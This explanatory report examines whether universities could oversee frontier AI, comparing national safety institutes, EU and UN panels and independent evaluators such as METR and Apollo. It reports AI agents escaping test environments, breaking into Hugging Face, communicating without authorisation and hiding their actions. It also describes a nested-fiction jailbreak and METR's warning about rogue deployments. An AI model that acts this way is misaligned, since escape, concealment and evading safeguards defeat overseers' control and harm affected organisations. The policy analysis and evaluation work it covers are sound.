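Dubljević claimed that review boards enjoy "widespread social trust", without giving polling figures. Older surveys offer some evidence that people trust academics. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults about AI in June 2018 and published the results in 2019. Half had a fair amount or a great deal of confidence in university researchers to develop AI in the public interest. That was the highest figure for any group, but only one percentage point above the US military's, and Facebook's was the lowest.

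A larger survey by the University of Queensland and KPMG, published in 2023, covered more than 17,000 people in 17 countries. Between 76% and 82% had at least moderate confidence in universities, research institutions and defence organisations to develop, use and govern AI in the public interest. Confidence in governments and companies was lower. The two surveys do not show a trend, because they covered different countries and counted different answers as confidence.

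Trust in universities generally has been weaker in the United States. Gallup found that 57% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education in 2015, 36% in 2024 and 42% in 2025. Republicans had much less confidence than Democrats. A university that found a popular American model too dangerous to release would therefore face a divided public. None of these polls measured support for giving a university the power to stop a company.

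Even if the public trusts professors, it has not given them permission to oversee AI. Nobody elects them, and voters can't remove them if they ban a useful product or approve a dangerous one. Dubljević wanted to give the public a larger role, but his scheme would have given people library access rather than a vote. *Who Owns the Knowledge?* (2025) recommended that universities take a leading role in regulating AI, but acknowledged that they lack a government's regulatory power. Its practical suggestions included licences for academic content, responsible open-source models and compulsory ethics courses.

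The seriousness of this objection depends on the university's role. A university needs no mandate to test a public chatbot or score a company's openness, just as a newspaper needs none to review a car. But it would need legal authority to act as a gatekeeper, because it would have power over other people's property and over what the public may buy. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, described a middle course to Times Higher Education. Academics can help write technical standards, as they do for other industries, and a public regulator can enforce them, as Britain's Civil Aviation Authority does when it certifies an aircraft.

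*Who Can Say No?* set out the main rules lawmakers would need if they gave a university the power to stop a model. It said the law should specify what evidence a stop requires and how long it lasts, and give the company a fast appeal. Anyone who overrides the supervisor should have to publish their name and their reason. The supervisor should also record its decisions not to act so that others can review them, because a regulator may hold a power for years and never use it.

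## Universities given official tasks in AI safety, 2024 to 2026

By October 2026, Singapore, Canada, India and China had each brought universities into a national AI safety institute or a similar body. The European Union and the United Nations had created scientific panels that professors can sit on. None of these arrangements lets a university stop a model. Britain and the United States, whose institutes had the earliest access to unreleased frontier models, had kept the testing inside government.

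### Why Britain and the United States test models themselves

Britain founded the first AI safety institute in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that developers should not assess their own models and that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. The institute receives models before release under voluntary agreements, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

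The United States announced its own institute the same month. Christina Knight, a former senior policy adviser there, explained the reasoning in an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, *Christina Knight on AI Safety Institutes and Testing Frontier AI Models* (Frazier, Knight and Patja, 2025). By then she worked for Scale AI, which sells data and testing to AI developers. Her interviewer, Kevin Frazier, asked why the government needed its own body when companies and universities already did safety research. Knight replied that many independent researchers lack the computing power for robust tests, whereas the government has plenty of money. She added that the government used to have more of the power to invent new technology and now had to balance the companies in San Francisco. She cited nuclear research and Bell Labs as examples, although Bell Labs belonged to AT&T.

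This is a good argument for public money, but not for making the testers civil servants. The government paid for nuclear research at Los Alamos while the University of California employed the scientists, and it could have paid for an AI testing laboratory in the same way.

Secrecy is a better reason. Knight said the institute's early mandate focused on weapons of mass destruction, hacking, and AI that could help develop other AI in harmful ways. Officials with security clearances can compare a model's answers with the state's secret knowledge of weapons, and they have no career reason to publish the result. A university could make that comparison only in a separate, closed facility. Knight did not make this argument, but it fits the mandate she described and Sunak's remark about national security.

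Being part of government did not give testers a legal right to examine AI models. The American institute relied on memorandums that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024, promising access to new models before and after release, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic to Share their Models with the U.S. Government* in Communications of the ACM. Knight counted ten AI safety institutes or similar offices in the world, and only the EU's AI Office was a regulator. A university that hosts an institute therefore gives up less legal power than it might seem, because most government institutes also have to ask developers for access.

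### Singapore's institute at Nanyang Technological University

Singapore has come closest to giving a university all of its official AI safety work. On May 22, 2024, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) the country's AI safety institute, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA kept overall responsibility, including policy and relations with other governments, and the centre does the technical work in partnership with it.

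A $50 million grant from IMDA and Singapore's National Research Foundation funds the centre, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*. The grant began in October 2022, more than a year and a half before the centre became a safety institute, so it also has to cover older duties, such as training 100 researchers and helping companies turn "trust technologies" into products. The agency that sets policy chose the testers, helps pay them and works alongside them, so the centre is probably less independent of its own government than of American AI developers.

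Singapore's institute concentrates its tests on two subjects that testers in London or San Francisco may neglect. The first is whether a model's safeguards work in languages other than English. The institute translated safety tests with its Japanese counterpart, and it worked with Canada's to check whether AI models that grade other models' answers do so consistently across languages. The second is agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Singapore and South Korea's institute tested whether agents leak data during routine work. Singapore's institute also studies emotional dependence on AI and people's habit of letting a machine think for them, the slow social effects that suit a university best.

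This work requires little cooperation from developers. In 2025, Singapore led an international network of institutes in testing two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages. Such tests need no permission and other scientists can repeat them, but they provide no information about unreleased models. In its account of its own work, the institute mentions no test of an unreleased frontier model.

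Singapore publishes its results and its methods, including the guide to testing whole systems described earlier. It also offers a free testing tool called Moonshot. The institute's formal influence on policy is advisory. According to the Digital Trust Centre's *About us*, it provides "science-based input" to Singapore's work on AI governance. IMDA could act on a bad result, but the university cannot do so on the agency's behalf.

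### Canada's professors and Canada's officials

Canada has divided the work of its AI Safety Institute between civil servants and academics. The federal innovation ministry leads the institute and runs projects on government priorities, including joint tests with other countries. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a charity that funds research, pays outside experts to study AI safety, according to the institute's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*.

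The government gave CIFAR C$27 million for this programme. Two professors direct it, Catherine Régis of the Université de Montréal and Nicolas Papernot of the University of Toronto (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). A scientific committee guides the research. According to CIFAR, its members come from CIFAR, the government's National Research Council and three national AI institutes with close ties to universities: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Academics therefore have a large say in what Canada studies, and the state directs the work less from day to day than in Singapore.

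The directors planned to begin with known and emerging risks rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival, according to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. Hemmadi (2025) reported that the first projects would last a year and cover subjects such as spotting AI-generated content and protecting privacy in health care.

The programme's grants are small. In 2025 it spent C$2.4 million on 12 projects, an average of C$200,000 each, which is less than the US$229,000 estimated earlier for the cheapest thorough test of one frontier model. Another C$1 million went to four Canadian projects in a British-led research effort on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Each project can receive up to C$165,000 a year, according to Brooks (2026) in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*.

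The Vector Institute evaluated the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. The models were already public, so Vector needed no special access. Google was one of the institute's founding sponsors, a kind of tie that an official evaluator would have to disclose, though it does not discredit the study.

Canada obtained more from OpenAI after a gunman killed people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the gunman from ChatGPT in June 2025 over worrying conversations but had not told the police. CKOM, a Canadian radio station, reported that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Sam Altman in March and said he would ask the safety institute to examine OpenAI's model and advise his office. In April Solomon announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at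 OpenAI protocols* (2026).

The minister sent this request to his own government's institute. A professor with a CIFAR grant could not have summoned OpenAI's chief executive to a meeting. But OpenAI still had to agree to the access, which concerned its procedures, and it did so under pressure from public anger. A minister may find it harder to win the same concession for a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

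The institute has since received C$50 million under the national AI strategy, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million for safe AI at LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit. LawZero, a counterweight that builds its own systems, could receive six times as much as the institute.

The institute did not publish its first blog post until July 2026. The post covered what evaluators should disclose about their tests. The institute may soon do more testing with Britain. On October 13, Canada and Britain renewed their partnership and agreed to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

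### India's unfinished hub

India's plan gives universities more formal roles than Canada's, but most of it has yet to happen. The government announced an AI safety institute in January 2025 on a "hub and spoke" model, in which universities, research bodies and companies join a central hub and take on projects, according to the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser. Each partner is to set up a "cell" that acts as a branch of the institute. The hub decides what each cell works on, according to IndiaAI, the government programme in charge.

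The 2025 call for partners was open to public technical institutes, private universities, companies and start-ups, so a firm that builds AI could apply to join the body that examines it. The eligibility rules asked for expertise and infrastructure and excluded applicants in legal or regulatory trouble, but they did not ban commercial ties to AI developers.

It is also unclear what power the institute would have. In December 2024 an opposition member of parliament, Derek O'Brien, asked the government whether it meant the institute to be an adviser rather than a regulator. The reply, in the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), covered India's place in international AI rankings and listed 27 planned data laboratories, but did not answer the question.

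The ministry had chosen eight research projects by then, seven of which included a university or technical institute. IIT Jodhpur was to study how to make a model forget things it had learned. IIIT Delhi and a government engineering centre were to build tools to assess fairness. A second round of five projects in 2025 covered deepfakes, gender bias in farming advice and a tool for attacking language models to find their weaknesses, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025).

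India still had only those 13 projects in October 2026. Ayush (2026) reported in *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* that Sudeep Shrivastava, the programme's chief operating officer, said it would add more after the "formal constitution" of the institute. The ministry had not advertised for a director until that May. Rudra Chaudhuri, a policy analyst, complained in the Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* that no Indian body devoted itself solely to testing the models that reach Indian users. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, which had won one of the first eight projects, said that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark, or standard test.

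India has no special access to frontier models either. In July 2026 officials were negotiating with the United States to join Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use an advanced model to find flaws in important software. India wanted to use the model to test its own digital systems, not to test the model itself. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports a senior official's statement that models India already had could do 60% to 70% of that job. A technical institute in Jodhpur is unlikely to get a right to examine the model if India's government needs another government's help to use it defensively.

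### China's network

In February 2025, around the time of an international AI summit in Paris, a group of Chinese organisations introduced the China AI Safety and Development Association as the country's counterpart to foreign safety institutes. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and a research academy under the industry ministry. The association is looser than an institute, and its members keep their own staff and budgets. Most of them depend heavily on the state.

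The association has mainly represented Chinese experts abroad. Its members test models under their own names. In July 2025, for example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an assessment of Chinese and foreign models for dangers such as help with biological weapons and hacking. It concluded that none had crossed its "red lines", though some had reached a level that called for stronger safeguards. The laboratory could test commercial models as a customer, without a right to see their developers' internal work.

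Tsinghua's expertise and conflict of interest are both unusual. Its researchers founded Zhipu, which makes the GLM frontier models, in 2019. Anyone who asked Tsinghua to judge Zhipu or one of its rivals would need to keep the reviewers well apart from the colleagues and former students who built the company.

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which also enforces censorship. The regulator can keep a product off the market. Professors may advise it, but neither the university nor the association has that power.

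### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has given independent experts the strongest formal role so far. Its 2024 AI Act provides for a scientific panel that can alert the European Commission to a dangerous model. The Commission adopted detailed rules for the panel in March 2025 and invited applications that summer for up to 60 places. Members serve as individuals, so their universities take on no duty.

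The law sets out a route from a professor's suspicion to a possible recall:

1. The Commission selects experts for their scientific or technical knowledge. They must be independent of any AI provider, publish a declaration of interests, keep secrets and take no instructions from anyone.
2. The panel advises the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models and helps it develop tests. If the panel needs information from a company, it can ask the Commission to demand it.
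3. The panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must give the facts and the panel's reasons, and name a contact at the company.
4. The AI Office informs a board of national representatives and may then investigate. It can demand documents and evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. It may appoint panel members to carry out the evaluation.
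5. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the company to reduce it, restrict sales, or withdraw the model. It can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An alert can also bring a model under stricter rules. The law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If a company reaches similar capabilities with less computing, the panel can alert the Commission that the model belongs in the same category.

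This design solves the problem that weakened Social Science One and the Meta election studies. The academics do not need the company's goodwill, because the Commission can compel the company to answer. The design also puts little strain on universities, because the experts need to recognise and explain a danger while public officials handle the legal work and the fines.

The panel may raise an alert, but nothing obliges the Commission to open an investigation, and it could decline to act on a well-founded alert if it feared a trade dispute with the United States. The experts also need to suspect something before the main powers can be used. They have no standing right to read a developer's training records or watch its internal tests. The law mainly covers models that companies place on the European market, so it helps much less with a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

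The independence rule may cause problems for universities because many leading computer scientists have had company funding at some time, as the Abdallas found. If the Commission excluded all of them, it would lose many of the people who know the models best. To accept those with only old grants, it would have to decide how long ago the funding must have ended. Published declarations at least let outsiders check that decision.

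The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. No qualified alert appears to have become public by early October. This record is short, but it covers the months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which would have been an obvious occasion to consider issuing one.

### Panels that weigh evidence

The United Nations has a similarly named panel with a very different job, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from a list the secretary-general had proposed. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States voting against. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

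The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI, excluding military uses, and reports to governments once a year. It must not tell governments what to do, and it cannot demand documents from companies or test models.

The International AI Safety Report works similarly, though it began earlier and focuses on the risks of advanced general-purpose AI. Governments commissioned it after the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Bengio was appointed to lead it. The first full edition, in January 2025, drew on 96 researchers and government officials, according to Hemmadi. A second followed in February 2026. The British institute provides the secretariat, and more than 30 countries and international bodies name people to an advisory panel. Academics write much of the report, and Bengio and his writers have the final say over its contents.

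Both panels can establish what experts agree on, which is useful when a company and its critics make opposite claims. But they depend on evidence that others choose to publish. If a developer keeps a worrying test result to itself, neither panel will know to ask about it. An annual report is also slow for a field where companies release new models every few months.

### Consortium members and incident responders

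American universities had a supporting role. In February 2024 the US AI Safety Institute launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations to help write guidelines on testing, risk management and the labelling of AI-generated content. Many universities joined, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Members signed a research agreement with the government and contributed staff time or other resources. They could influence the methods evaluators use, but they did not get the access to unreleased models that OpenAI and Anthropic promised the institute.

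The companies sat in the same working groups as the academics, which brings in practical knowledge and lets developers help write the standards by which others will judge them. The government could also change the agenda. Wired magazine reported that in March 2025 the institute sent members a revised agreement that dropped AI safety and fairness from the skills it wanted from them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A few months later the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

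Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which also runs the CERT Coordination Center, set up a team in 2023 to respond to security incidents and flaws in AI systems. The team handles reported flaws much as the centre handles those in ordinary software.

In April 2025, the centre published two ways to bypass the safeguards of several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In one, a user asked the chatbot to imagine a fictional scene, then a second scene inside the first, where its usual rules seemed not to apply. The same method worked on competing companies' products, so one company might have repaired its own chatbot without knowing that its rivals had the same fault.

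Like the centre, the team depends on other people's reports and cannot order a repair. It also does not usually examine the most important question before a release, whether the model is too dangerous to offer at all. In September 2024, the government's standards agency also awarded Carnegie Mellon $6 million for a research centre on how to measure AI systems. That centre develops better tests and leaves decisions about particular models to others.

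### The arrangements compared

The table applies the five tests to each arrangement as it stood in October 2026.

| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Competence | Capacity | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's institute | State agency appoints and helps pay | Mostly public models | Strong on languages and agents | Permanent centre | Advice |
| Canada's CIFAR programme | State pays; academics help choose the work | Public models | Broad | Small grants | None |
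| India's hub | Ministry controls it; companies may join | No special access | Strong institutes, few tests | 13 projects | Undefined |
| China's association | State influence; Tsinghua's links to Zhipu | Public models | Strong | Members' own staff | None of its own |
| EU scientific panel | Strict rules, public declarations | Through the Commission | Experts chosen for the task | Up to 60 people | Can prompt an investigation |
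| UN panel and International AI Safety Report | Many governments involved | Mostly published evidence | Broad | Roughly yearly reports | None |
| US consortium | Developers are members; state sets agenda | No unreleased models through membership | Broad | Members' own resources | None |
| Carnegie Mellon's incident team | Works within a Defense Department-sponsored centre | Flaws that people report | Strong on security | Permanent team | Can publish flaws |

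## The search for outside overseers after the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, no public body in which universities take part had the right to observe a developer's internal tests. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a hacking exercise escaped onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

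### Why companies' own checks lost credibility

OpenAI's agents had also communicated with one another without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI spent the following months reviewing its agents' actions and notifying the organisations affected. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had escaped supposedly sealed test environments and entered other organisations' real systems, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet examined the state's count.

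Developers usually invite outsiders to test a model shortly before its release, but the agents in the 2026 incidents caused damage earlier, during the companies' own tests. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, told Axios in July that release is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". Some evaluators therefore want to test models during training.

The companies had received a warning in May, when METR, the evaluation non-profit, published a risk report based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without human knowledge. In April, Hashim had also argued in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*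 that no frontier developer should get to decide whether its own model is safe to release.

The Hugging Face inquiry also showed the limits of what outside investigators can do. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, investigated at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output Greenblatt called "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The investigators still told the public far more than it had known. The incidents are evidence that developers need outside scrutiny, but weaker evidence that three people with a week's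 access can provide it.

### The September pledges and the White House accord

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models and promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models. Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow.

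On September 29, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord at the White House. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, according to NPR. The accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He had recently praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC (2026).

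That wording allowed a company to choose either a university or a business partner. Anthropic chose a business partner. Its first embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expected to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic is also paying for Faculty's work directly. The joint business seems to breach the AI Evaluator Forum's minimum conditions.

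Anthropic said that the work was too urgent to wait, even though nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It also said that the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. It was talking to METR and other non-profits that planned to try out parts of the idea with their own money. In the autumn of 2026, developers were still choosing their own examiners. Some legislators wanted to make outside checks compulsory, and Illinois had already passed a law that will require audits from 2028, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) noted.

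### What people proposed for universities in 2026

Remzi Arpaci-Dusseau, the founding dean of the computing and AI college at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told an alumni webinar in 2026 that AI companies fear a competitor will get far ahead and that "a counterbalance needs to be somewhere". He thought a university was a perfect place for one because it could give a clear-eyed, balanced view (WisBusiness, *UW AI dean says universities should be ‘counterbalance’ to industry*, 2026).

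His examples were problems that anyone can study in products already on sale, such as chatbots giving fashionable but shallow business advice and students coming to depend on them. The counterweight he was asking for needs no special access. In the same talk he called AI a huge opportunity to build new companies. A college that acts as a counterweight and also builds companies could end up criticising an industry in which its professors own shares.

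Nearly 200 people from universities, government and industry had met at the University at Buffalo in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack, to discuss AI for the public good. They complained in University at Buffalo's *The Buffalo Statement for Public AI* (2026) that private interests had dominated the agenda for AI. They wanted universities to act as "convenors, translators, and stewards", and asked for:

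- public computing infrastructure, built in partnership with universities;
- compulsory transparency about training data and the use of AI;
- explicit human accountability for autonomous systems;
- public AI governance that draws on universities' existing review procedures.

Most of this is research capacity and a voice in policy. The participants said that public infrastructure makes oversight possible, and their best example was Empire AI, a computing centre shared by universities in New York State. A public body could set rules for the models that researchers run there, but it would have no say over models in OpenAI's data centres. The review procedures the participants praised are similar to those Dubljević recommended, which do not cover a company's own experiments.

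Two days after Amodei's pledge, The EDU Ledger published *A Kill Switch Is Not Governance*, an essay about colleges as well as lawmakers. It presented the debate over frontier AI as a question of who gets to decide how far the technology should go.

Hollis Robbins, a literary scholar and former university administrator, thought universities had disqualified themselves. In August she wrote in *Universities would prefer not to* that they have no influence over the pace of frontier development and "no standing even to have a voice". She compared the roughly 400 GPUs that ten universities got through Empire AI, after two years and $340 million, with the 100,000 that xAI installed in Memphis in 122 days. She also thought that most universities were too busy with enrolment, athletics and arguments about the curriculum to notice what was happening.

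The comparison of GPUs concerns building models, not examining them. Her complaint about inattention is more damaging, because a university that has not worked out how its own students should use AI will struggle to persuade a government to let it supervise OpenAI. Even so, she credited Berkeley with Chatbot Arena, a major public platform for comparing models, so academics there had evidently been paying attention.

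By November Robbins was making a different argument, in *Universities Need to be Bolder* (2026). She observed that the organisations that test AI models are young start-ups and non-profits outside the university, but she didn't urge universities to replace them. She argued that because AI can now check old papers for errors very cheaply, universities can't justify their cost by offering checking alone and should pose questions that nobody has thought of. She was writing about checking in research generally, and the argument works less well for AI safety. Greenblatt's experience with unreliable AI analysts suggests that checking what a swarm of agents has done is still difficult and expensive.

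Arpaci-Dusseau, the Buffalo participants and Robbins did not ask for a university to have the power to stop a model's training or release. The incidents led presidents and chief executives to discuss outside oversight, but these university figures were still mostly discussing research, teaching and public debate.

### Two sceptics inside the academy

One critic of the Buffalo Statement was Alex Reid, a professor of digital rhetoric on the same campus. His *Post Hoc Public AI* (2026) reconstructed the reasoning he thought universities were using.

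1. AI is going to change society on a large scale.
2. When society changes that much, universities have to adapt.
3. They also owe the public a service.
4. The way to respond to AI is to help build it, run its infrastructure and govern it.
5. So universities should remake themselves and use AI for everyone's benefit.

Reid objected that universities usually leave the fourth step unstated, although the conclusion depends on it. Someone who accepts the first three steps could just as well decide that universities should resist AI. He added that this position is hard to argue for once a university has invested in the infrastructure. He also found the definition of public AI circular, since AI seems to become public when public institutions take part, and they take part because public AI requires them to.

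The logical point is sound and useful for judging proposals about oversight. The fourth step combines three activities that a university could separate. It could refuse to build AI or buy a data centre and still test other people's models. It might even test them better, because it would have no investment of its own to defend. Reid's argument therefore weakens the case for public AI infrastructure but does little to weaken the case for independent evaluators.

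Reid was less fair about competition. The participants had written that universities cannot outspend big technology companies but can "out purpose" them, and that different purposes need not compete. He took this to mean that universities would steer AI by adopting a purpose that does not compete with the companies'. An evaluator can do its job without competing with a company's business, but it must be willing to cost the company money, and the statement gives little indication of how a university would do that.

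The political scientist Kevin Munger was more hopeful about universities than about the people in them. In *Saving Academics from Themselves* (2026), he argued that universities could be a "temporal counterweight" to short-term trends because they work slowly and last for centuries. Academics have measured the same things in the same way for decades, as in the American National Election Studies. Almost no company has a reason to do this, and politicians can easily cut the funding of an inconvenient government survey.

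Munger's doubts concern academics' incentives. They accept lower pay in return for tenure, which guarantees that nobody can tell them what to do. Peer review is breaking down as submissions increase, and a bad study that goes viral still counts towards promotion. He worried that many social scientists would try to ban AI from research to protect their way of life, and thought a "university of Luddites" could not help anyone deal with a changing world.

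People who dislike taking orders make good critics but are harder to organise into a team that must test what a contract specifies. Rewarding viral findings pushes evaluators towards alarming conclusions, whereas company money might push them towards reassuring ones. Munger was not proposing that universities oversee developers, and his argument supports slow studies of AI's social effects more than urgent tests of new models.

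### METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Redwood Research

The work went mainly to organisations that already specialised in it. In 2022, Beth Barnes, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI, started a project that grew into METR. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral third party should develop AI evaluations and felt she could argue for safety more effectively from outside. METR had 20 employees in 2024 and still had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026.

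METR's funding has grown faster than its staff. It received $13.6 million in contributions in 2024. In August 2026 it announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, CNBC reported. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because donors may pay a commitment over several years. In October 2024, for instance, METR announced about $17 million through a group of donors called the Audacious Project (*New Support Through The Audacious Project*, 2024). That is more than its total contributions for the year, so some of the money presumably arrived later.

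METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it accepts model access and free usage from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to its *Featured Research*. It sometimes tests published models without involving the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that METR tested this way in early 2025. METR can test unreleased models only if the developer invites it to.

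METR has criticised a company that gave it access. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, and it gave METR non-public material with which to review the argument. METR replied in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that it did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. METR criticised Anthropic's reasoning but did not find that the risk was high. Despite the criticism, Anthropic was still negotiating with METR about embedded evaluation that autumn.

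The other three are less similar than people often assume.

- Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme, or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Apollo Research announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose. It planned to open a Washington office in June and hire more staff later in the year, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026).
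- Transluce is a non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems.
- Redwood Research, also a non-profit, took part in the Hugging Face inquiry but was not among the evaluators OpenAI chose in November.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that refusing payment for an assessment does not prove that an evaluator is independent. The evaluator also has to consider whether it would lose business by publishing an unfavourable report. METR has no fees to lose, but without access to new models it would have much less to offer its donors. A university would be in a stronger position because it would still have students to teach if OpenAI stopped inviting it to assess models.

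### The OpenAI dismissals

In early October a public dispute arose over OpenAI's relations with outside evaluators. The company had just dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had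 leaked company secrets, which he denied. Wang warned remaining employees that they could also be fired if they raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI gave a different account. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. On October 9, its research leaders added that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. They also said that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it was completing contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

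The public evidence does not show who is right. A developer has to protect its secrets, and it may become less willing to give outsiders access if employees ignore the agreed channels. But OpenAI's statement did not say what the further breach was, so nobody outside the company could check the claim. The former employees also had an interest in presenting their dismissals as retaliation.

Even if OpenAI's account is completely accurate, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. An embedded evaluator needs employees to point out problems that do not appear in the files. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. Tenure lets a professor ask awkward questions without fear of dismissal, but it would not protect the employees who answer.

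The three had written about their concerns to OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor, chairs that committee, so their letter went to one of the few academics with formal power inside a frontier developer. They asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor models and protect open discussion. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

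### The November agreements

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | Main subject | Extent | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | Two reports, with confidential material redacted |
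| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run; a second assessment still under discussion | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers working at OpenAI | Some lessons; the main readers are OpenAI's staff |

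Apollo's task shows what a thorough assessment involves. Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert OpenAI's control, that models do not try to do so even in demanding tests, that they have not tried during internal use, and that any attempt would be visible in their reasoning. In the first stage, OpenAI will provide unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and records of suspicious behaviour.

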